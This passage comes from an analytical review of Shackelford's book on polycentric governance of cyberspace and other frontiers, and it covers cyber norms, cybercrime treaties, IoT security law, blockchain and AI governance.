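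Shackelford acknowledges much of this. He calls his conclusions "at best correlations" and mentions incomplete data and many confounding variables. He is less careful when he writes that empirical studies give modest support to the idea that smaller agreements improve on the status quo. He cites a 1994 paper by the economist Scott Barrett, but that paper presents a theoretical model, and Shackelford quotes its statement that self-enforcing environmental agreements "may not be able to improve substantially upon the noncooperative outcome".

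The absence of cyber wars may have other causes. In another chapter that Shackelford and colleagues summarize, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen use a wargame survey experiment and a case study to argue that leaders often choose cyber operations to avoid escalation. A hack lets a government show displeasure with little downside. If they are right, states may be refraining from cyber war out of self-interest, and governance may have contributed little.

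Researchers could run better tests within cyberspace by comparing industries that share information about attacks with similar industries that do not, or by comparing prosecutions before and after countries join the Budapest Convention. Anne Boustead and Shackelford acknowledge in the same volume that such research is difficult, partly because companies and governments have little incentive to publicize their decisions, and recommend publishing more data.

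### The case for polycentric governance, and its dangers

The positive case therefore depends mainly on reasoning and examples. Shackelford argues that small groups with a narrow subject can agree faster than the whole UN, and that members are more likely to follow rules they chose themselves. Several groups can also test different methods at once. Large institutions sometimes grow out of small ones, as the World Trade Organization did from a trade agreement among 23 members.

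Shackelford's main analogy is with investment law. No global treaty protects foreign investors, but states have signed more than 3,000 bilateral treaties, which together form a network of protections. He thinks such treaties, along with trade agreements, could also help protect intellectual property and cybersecurity. The analogy is weaker than it looks. Two countries can protect each other's investors without anyone else's help, but promising not to hack each other doesn't protect them from criminals in a third country.

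The examples from cybersecurity are more convincing. Banks pool warnings about attacks through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a member-owned non-profit. Emergency response teams from around the world work together in a forum called FIRST. Members of both gain directly from taking part, and a bank that learns of a new attack can protect itself whatever Russia or China decides.

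Shackelford also warns that separate bodies can produce gridlock and fragmented rules that contradict one another. Negotiators often respond by writing rules so broad that everyone can read them differently. The G7 and G20, two groups of large economies, have both called for protecting civilian critical infrastructure without defining what the protection covers. Small agreements can also encourage free riders and leave out vulnerable countries. He adds that they may make matters worse if governments substitute them for wider action.

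His remedy is to build the small agreements into a wider one, as he thinks happened with climate change. Individual countries and clubs would announce "Cyber Peace Pledges" on matters such as critical infrastructure and cybercrime, and these would create momentum towards a global agreement. But cyber pledges would be harder to check than climate pledges, and therefore less useful, because governments conduct cyber attacks in secret and usually deny them, while other countries can estimate how much coal a country burns. In *Cyber Peace*, Rob Knake and Adam Shostack propose a partial answer, a network of data-gathering tools that would give the public evidence of violations, somewhat as public seismographs detect nuclear tests.

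### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France announced the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace on 12 November 2018. It is a short statement of principles, including protecting civilian infrastructure, keeping the internet accessible and making elections harder to hack. It has much of what Shackelford looks for, since companies and universities could sign alongside governments without waiting for consensus at the UN.

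More than 50 countries, 130 companies and 90 universities and non-governmental groups signed on the first day. Shackelford and colleagues report that the coalition had grown to 77 countries and more than 600 companies by early 2020. The United States, the most notable absentee in 2018, joined in November 2021, but Russia and China have not.

This is a good record of recruitment, and the American decision supports the idea that a club can attract reluctant states later. There is much less evidence that the Call has changed anyone's conduct. It is non-binding and has no penalties, and two of the states with the most capable hackers never accepted it. An hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia attacked the Viasat satellite network, cutting off thousands of users in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The Call did fit one part of Shackelford's account by giving governments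 and companies a common text to build on. He also hoped it would help lead to a "Digital Geneva Convention", a treaty to protect civilians online, but this has not happened.

### UN talks and Mueller's objection

The UN has gone further with norms than the book's argument might suggest. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure. The next round of talks failed in 2017. In December 2018 the General Assembly set up two groups on the same subject. The United States favoured the smaller one, and Russia had proposed the other, which was open to every UN member. This was clearly duplication, but both groups reached agreement in 2021. In July 2025 states agreed to replace the open group's successor with a permanent forum.

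The norms are still voluntary, however. Shackelford and colleagues summarize a chapter by Frédérick Douzet, Aude Géry and François Delerue, who conclude that states want to keep their ability to conduct offensive operations and now also compete to shape the rules. Similarly, the historian Jason Healey said in 2014 that the US government liked cyberspace as a "Wild West" because this left it freer to attack.

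A few days before the Paris Call, Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argued instead that norms would not work in practice until states agreed that cyberspace is a global commons and "a non-sovereign space". Shackelford quotes him in a footnote. The argument deserves to be taken seriously because governments that disagree about sovereignty can sign the same norm and mean different things by it. One may think that a rule against interference forbids hacking a power grid, while another thinks it also forbids foreign news sites.

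Mueller's condition would be very hard to meet, because governments that filter the internet would have to give up the claim on which they base their controls. It also conflicts with Shackelford's view of cyberspace as a pseudo commons, which includes national jurisdiction. He supports a norm that states should stop attacks coming from their own territory, which requires them to have authority there.

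The other frontiers offer limited support for Mueller's view. The ban on claiming territory in outer space has not led to binding rules on debris, and the Montreal Protocol worked without any agreement that the atmosphere was a commons. Agreement on cyberspace's legal status would probably remove one source of confusion, but states would still be reluctant to give up useful weapons.

Cybercrime is the area where states have managed to write binding rules, by relying on sovereignty. Members of the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, make certain acts crimes under their own laws and help one another's police collect evidence. The convention had about 80 parties by 2025. Russia refused to join and proposed a UN treaty instead, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. More than 60 states signed that treaty in Hanoi in October 2025, though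 the United States did not. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

The UN treaty is further evidence against Shackelford's claim that smaller deals are replacing global treaties. It also partly supports his account of how clubs grow, because its drafters took many of its offences from the Budapest Convention. But it has created the kind of overlap he warns about. Human rights groups and technology companies objected that its safeguards are too weak and that governments could use it to pursue critics and security researchers abroad. A government that wants evidence about a dissident may now be able to choose whichever treaty has weaker safeguards.

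## The Internet of Things, AI and the book's reception

### Why insecure devices are a collective action problem

On 21 October 2016, attackers used a huge number of hijacked household devices to flood Dyn, a company that helped direct internet users to websites. Twitter, Netflix and other popular services were hard to reach for much of the day. The attackers controlled the devices through a program called Mirai, which got in by trying about sixty factory-set usernames and passwords. In his 2017 proposal, Shackelford cited the attack and said he planned to give the Internet of Things special emphasis in the last part of the book.

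Shackelford often prefers the wider term "Internet of Everything", which also covers the people, processes and data around the devices. In *Governing the Internet of Everything*, he dates the real growth of connected devices to about 2010, when always-on connections, fast data analysis and cheap sensors became available together. He uses Mirai to show how a weakness in one place can cause damage in another. He mentions hijacked light bulbs, though Mirai mostly infected cameras, video recorders and home routers.

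Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a camera secure costs the manufacturer $2, and that an insecure one does $5 of damage to strangers over its life. The secure camera would leave people $3 better off overall. But shoppers cannot see the difference, and a hijacked camera usually keeps working, so its owner may never notice. A company that spends the $2 has to raise its price or accept a smaller profit, while strangers get the benefit and rivals can save the money and still benefit from the company's spending.

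The commons analogy fits better here than it did for denial-of-service attacks. An attacker wants to cause damage, but a camera maker only wants to save $2 and might accept a rule that made all its competitors spend the same. The camera is still a private good, so the damage is closer to factory pollution than to overfishing.

Pressure from customers seems unlikely to solve the problem. Shackelford cites a 2014 survey in which 87 percent of respondents had never heard of the "Internet of Things". More people know about it now, but a buyer who understands the risk still has little reason to pay to protect strangers.

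Shackelford notes that domestic abusers use smart devices to harass and monitor their victims. Better protection against hackers would not help when the abuser set up the thermostat or door lock and so has a valid password.

### An "all of the above" approach

Shackelford thinks that purely voluntary policies and heavy regulation both have serious drawbacks. In *The Future of Frontiers*, he calls for an "all of the above" approach, with measures at several levels.

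Companies would build security into products from the start and share what they learn about attacks. They would also write codes of conduct, which the EU's data protection law encourages. Shackelford's examples of companies organizing themselves are the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, led by Microsoft, and the Trusted IoT Alliance. Civil society would test products, as Consumer Reports does with its Digital Standard. Governments would publish frameworks, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary cybersecurity framework, and certify good practice, as Britain does with Cyber Essentials Plus.

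He cites surveys in which companies with better security paid less for each customer record they lost. Those savings give a company good reason to protect its own data, but little reason to spend $2 securing a camera whose failure will hurt somebody else. The surveys therefore do not show that the market will make devices secure.

Shackelford also mentions a national board to investigate cyber attacks the way aviation investigators study plane crashes. After the book came out, the United States tried a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in February 2022. It published several reports but could not compel companies to hand over evidence, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. The idea was practical enough for a government to adopt, but such a board is vulnerable if it depends on one administration's support.

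Internationally, Shackelford wants stronger enforcement of the norm that states do not let attacks come from their own territory. UN experts had said only that states "should" follow it. Internet-connected devices make the norm harder to apply. Those in the Mirai botnet were spread across many countries, with large numbers in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, and each government could see only a small part of the attack.

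Most of these ideas are sensible, but Shackelford doesn't rank them or estimate what each would achieve. It would be hard to know which measure had caused a fall in attacks, and a supporter could always explain a rise by saying that one of the levels was missing.

### What a shared ledger can secure

Shackelford puts some of his hope in blockchain, a list of records shared by many computers so that everyone can inspect it but nobody controls it alone. He sees it as a way to build trust between people who have no central authority to rely on, and cites a survey in which adoption by the IoT industry doubled during 2018.

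A software update for a camera shows what such a ledger can do:

1. The manufacturer finishes the update and computes its fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The manufacturer signs the fingerprint with a secret key and adds it to the ledger.
3. Many computers store the new entry. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so a change to an old entry would no longer match the later ones.
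4. The camera downloads the update, computes the fingerprint for itself, and installs the update only if the two match.

A criminal who swaps in a fake update will fail at the last step. The manufacturer also cannot secretly send one customer a different version or later deny what it released. Ordinary digital signatures already stop most fake updates without a ledger, so the ledger mainly adds a public history that is hard to rewrite.

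The ledger cannot make the software good. If an update contains a mistake, the ledger will hold the correct fingerprint of faulty software. A thief who steals the manufacturer's key can post a malicious update that looks genuine. A camera that attackers already control can skip the check. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt, it will stop issuing updates.

A ledger of this kind would not have stopped Mirai, because the malware logged in with valid passwords and didn't need to alter any records. A rule against shared factory passwords would have done much more to stop it.

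Shackelford acknowledges several limits of blockchains. None had grown large enough to search the whole web, hackers remained a concern, and anyone who controls more than half of a blockchain's processing power can undermine it. Small devices are also a problem, because a cheap camera has too little memory to store a large ledger. It would have to get the ledger's contents from somebody's server, and its owner would have to trust that server.

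He would also use the technology at the other frontiers. The International Seabed Authority could give people in landlocked countries a digital coin entitling them to a share of mining income, which they could check on a smartphone. Other proposed coins would pay for carbon credits and ocean health. He hopes these schemes could revive the purpose of the common heritage of mankind.

But common heritage failed because rich countries did not want to share the money, not because of bad record-keeping. A ledger can show that a mining company owes a payment, but it can't make the company pay. Some blockchains also harm another frontier, the atmosphere. Shackelford reports that Bitcoin used more energy than Serbia and caused over 17 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year, though newer designs need far less energy.

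Shackelford lists IBM and the shipping company Maersk among the organizations exploring blockchain. The two had built a shared cargo ledger called TradeLens, but they closed it in early 2023 because too little of the industry had joined. The ledger needed their rivals' cooperation to be useful, so the technology faced a collective action problem of its own.

### Device rules in 2026

When Shackelford was writing, the main American example of a law on the security of connected devices was a 2018 California law that required "reasonable" security features from January 2020. He was unsure whether one state, even one with such a large economy, could improve device security everywhere. The EU has since gone much further than the United States.

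| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (2024) | Makers of most connected products sold in the EU | Secure design, security updates for at least five years in most cases, and reports of flaws that attackers are using |
| US IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act (2020) | Federal agencies | Buying only devices that meet NIST standards |
| US Cyber Trust Mark (2024) | Companies that volunteer | Meeting a security standard in return for a label |
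| California device law (2018) | Makers of devices sold in California | Reasonable security, such as a different password for each device |

The EU law takes effect in stages. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. The design rules apply from 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A separate EU rule has required basic protections in wireless devices since August 2025.

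The American label has had a harder start. UL Solutions, which the government chose to run the programme, withdrew in December 2025. A June 2025 executive order would require the label on consumer devices that the federal government buys from January 2027, but private buyers could still choose devices without one.

Shackelford borrows a list of rule types from Elinor Ostrom and Sue Crawford that helps compare the two approaches. Choice rules set out what people must or may do, information rules cover what they have to tell one another, and payoff rules attach rewards or penalties. The EU law has all three, while the American label mainly informs shoppers. Shoppers could then recognize the secure camera, but they would still pay the extra $2 while strangers avoided the $5 of damage. A fine gives the manufacturer a financial reason to improve security whether or not shoppers care about it.

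The EU law is polycentric in some respects. Standards bodies write much of the technical detail, national authorities enforce the law, and most manufacturers may assess their own products. Shackelford favours bottom-up governance with "common standards and baseline rules" to deal with free riders, and the law fits that description fairly well. But he also argues that self-regulation adapts faster than top-down rules, whereas the EU decided it could not rely on self-regulation. Its law has force because foreign companies want to sell to Europeans, much as satellite operators accept American debris rules to reach American customers.

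Cameras that were on sale before December 2027 do not have to meet the EU's new design rules unless their makers substantially change them, so many insecure devices will stay online for years. Shackelford also worried that consumers in some countries would be able to buy only less secure devices. Manufacturers may decide that a single secure design is cheaper than two, but the EU law does not require them to sell it elsewhere.

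### AI in the book and in *Governing AI*

AI appears to have only a small part in the book. None of the publisher's chapter summaries mentions it, and the one for chapter 6, where Shackelford looks ahead, lists connected devices, blockchain and critical infrastructure. In *The Future of Frontiers*, he lists AI with quantum computing and blockchain as technologies that could help or harm cyber peace in an arms race between attackers and defenders. He treats it there as a tool that people use in cyberspace rather than something that needs its own system of governance.

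Before the book came out, Shackelford wrote about AI in a separate article. In *Governing AI*, Shackelford and Dockery (2019) observe that states, national governments and international bodies were all considering rules for AI, with little sense of how their efforts could build on one another. They call for new approaches to "nested governance", particularly among the United States, the European Union and China, and give special attention to self-driving cars.

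Self-driving cars show why nesting, the last of Ostrom's design principles, might be useful. In the United States, the federal government sets vehicle safety standards, while the states license drivers and write most traffic law. A self-driving car is both vehicle and driver, so neither level can regulate it well without knowing what the other is doing. The principle is easy to apply here because governments already have authority over roads, but they have much less over an AI system that a foreign company trains abroad.

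UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the leaders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, have called for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee the most powerful AI. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls such consolidation premature and considers the current mix of efforts beneficial. This position supports polycentric governance for now but leaves room for a central body later.

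### Whether AI risk resembles a commons

Shackelford's approach to AI relies on research about common-pool resources such as fisheries and forests, but much of AI is not a common-pool resource. The chips that train large models are private goods, and their owners can easily refuse to share them. It is hard to keep people from getting a model that its developer has published for anyone to download, but one person's download doesn't leave less for others.

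A few AI-related resources do fit the model of a commons. One is public trust, which convincing fakes wear down just as online fraud does. Another is the test questions researchers use to measure what a model can do, because a question loses its value once its answer leaks into training data. The people who rely on shared tests are also a fairly small group with a common interest in protecting them, which is the setting Ostrom studied.

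The risk of a serious accident is a collective action problem even though nothing gets used up. A company that skips a safety test saves time and money but puts everyone at risk. Companies might all be better off if they all tested carefully, but each worries about falling behind.

A small club can still do some good before everyone joins, as Shackelford argues for climate change. For example, if ten careless companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 65 percent. If five of them become careful enough to remove their share of the risk, that chance falls to about 41 percent.

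Deliberate misuse is different because a criminal needs only one company's help. If nine companies refuse to help plan an attack and a tenth agrees, the refusals may delay the criminal, but they do not reduce the danger to a tenth. A club therefore offers little protection against misuse unless it includes every company with a capable model or can stop outsiders from building one.

The ozone case may be a better guide to AI than the village commons. As with CFCs, only a few companies can make the most advanced AI models, so regulators have few to monitor. But the CFC makers had a substitute, and an AI company that gives up a dangerous, profitable system may not have one.

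### Endorsements, reviews and citations

Most of the praise for the book comes from five endorsements on its publisher's page for Shackelford. Publishers select endorsements to help sell a book, so these are weak evidence of the book's quality.

Michael Schmitt of the University of Exeter, who edited a well-known manual on international law in cyberspace, says the most about the book's argument. He highlights the finding that cyberspace is an "imperfect commons" and calls the polycentric approach practical and inclusive. Brett Frischmann of Villanova University praises the book's breadth and wit, though he was likely to be sympathetic because Shackelford uses his work on the commons. Both call the book a "must-read".

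Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University likes the book's stories and its message that there is no single way to govern cyberspace. Adam Segal, who directs a programme on digital policy, calls it "intellectually ambitious", and Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology admires its range of sources. None of the five discusses whether the book's evidence shows that polycentric governance works.

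The publisher's page quotes one independent review, by J. A. Stever in *Choice*, a magazine that helps academic librarians decide what to buy. The short extract describes Shackelford as extending polycentric theory to "non-traditional areas" and calls the book "innovative". That is a fair description of what he set out to do, but it doesn't assess whether the theory, developed for local resources, also works for global ones.

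As of 14 April 2026, Cambridge Core, the publisher's website, listed nine works that cite the book, a modest number after six years. This probably understates the book's use, because such counts miss many American law reviews, where Shackelford publishes much of his work.

One work that uses the book is the 2022 volume *Cyber Peace*, which Shackelford co-edited. In the introduction, he and his co-writers cite the book once for the use of polycentric ideas in internet governance and again for an argument based on Johan Galtung, who defined violence as the cause of a gap between what is and what could have been. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis today counts as violence because doctors can treat the disease, whereas the same death in the eighteenth century may have been unavoidable. Shackelford and his co-writers extend this to technology, arguing that the harm of failing to relieve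 suffering grows as our abilities improve. Since Shackelford is developing his own ideas here, these citations don't show that other scholars have adopted them.

In the same volume, Marlin-Bennett criticizes cyber peace by examining what the term means and whether its parts belong together, which the endorsements do not do. But she was responding mainly to the concept as Shackelford had developed it across several publications, not to the new book's comparison of the frontiers.

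Shackelford's articles have drawn some of the interest in his ideas. Bruce Schneier, a prominent writer on computer security, cited Shackelford's 2013 article on cyber peace in a 2018 book about connected devices. H2O's *AI and the Law*, an open casebook for law students, assigns three sections of *Governing AI* as an overview of how companies and international bodies can govern AI. In his proposal for *Governing New Frontiers*, Shackelford said he would use the book in his courses at Indiana and require it in the cybersecurity courses he taught for the US Army.
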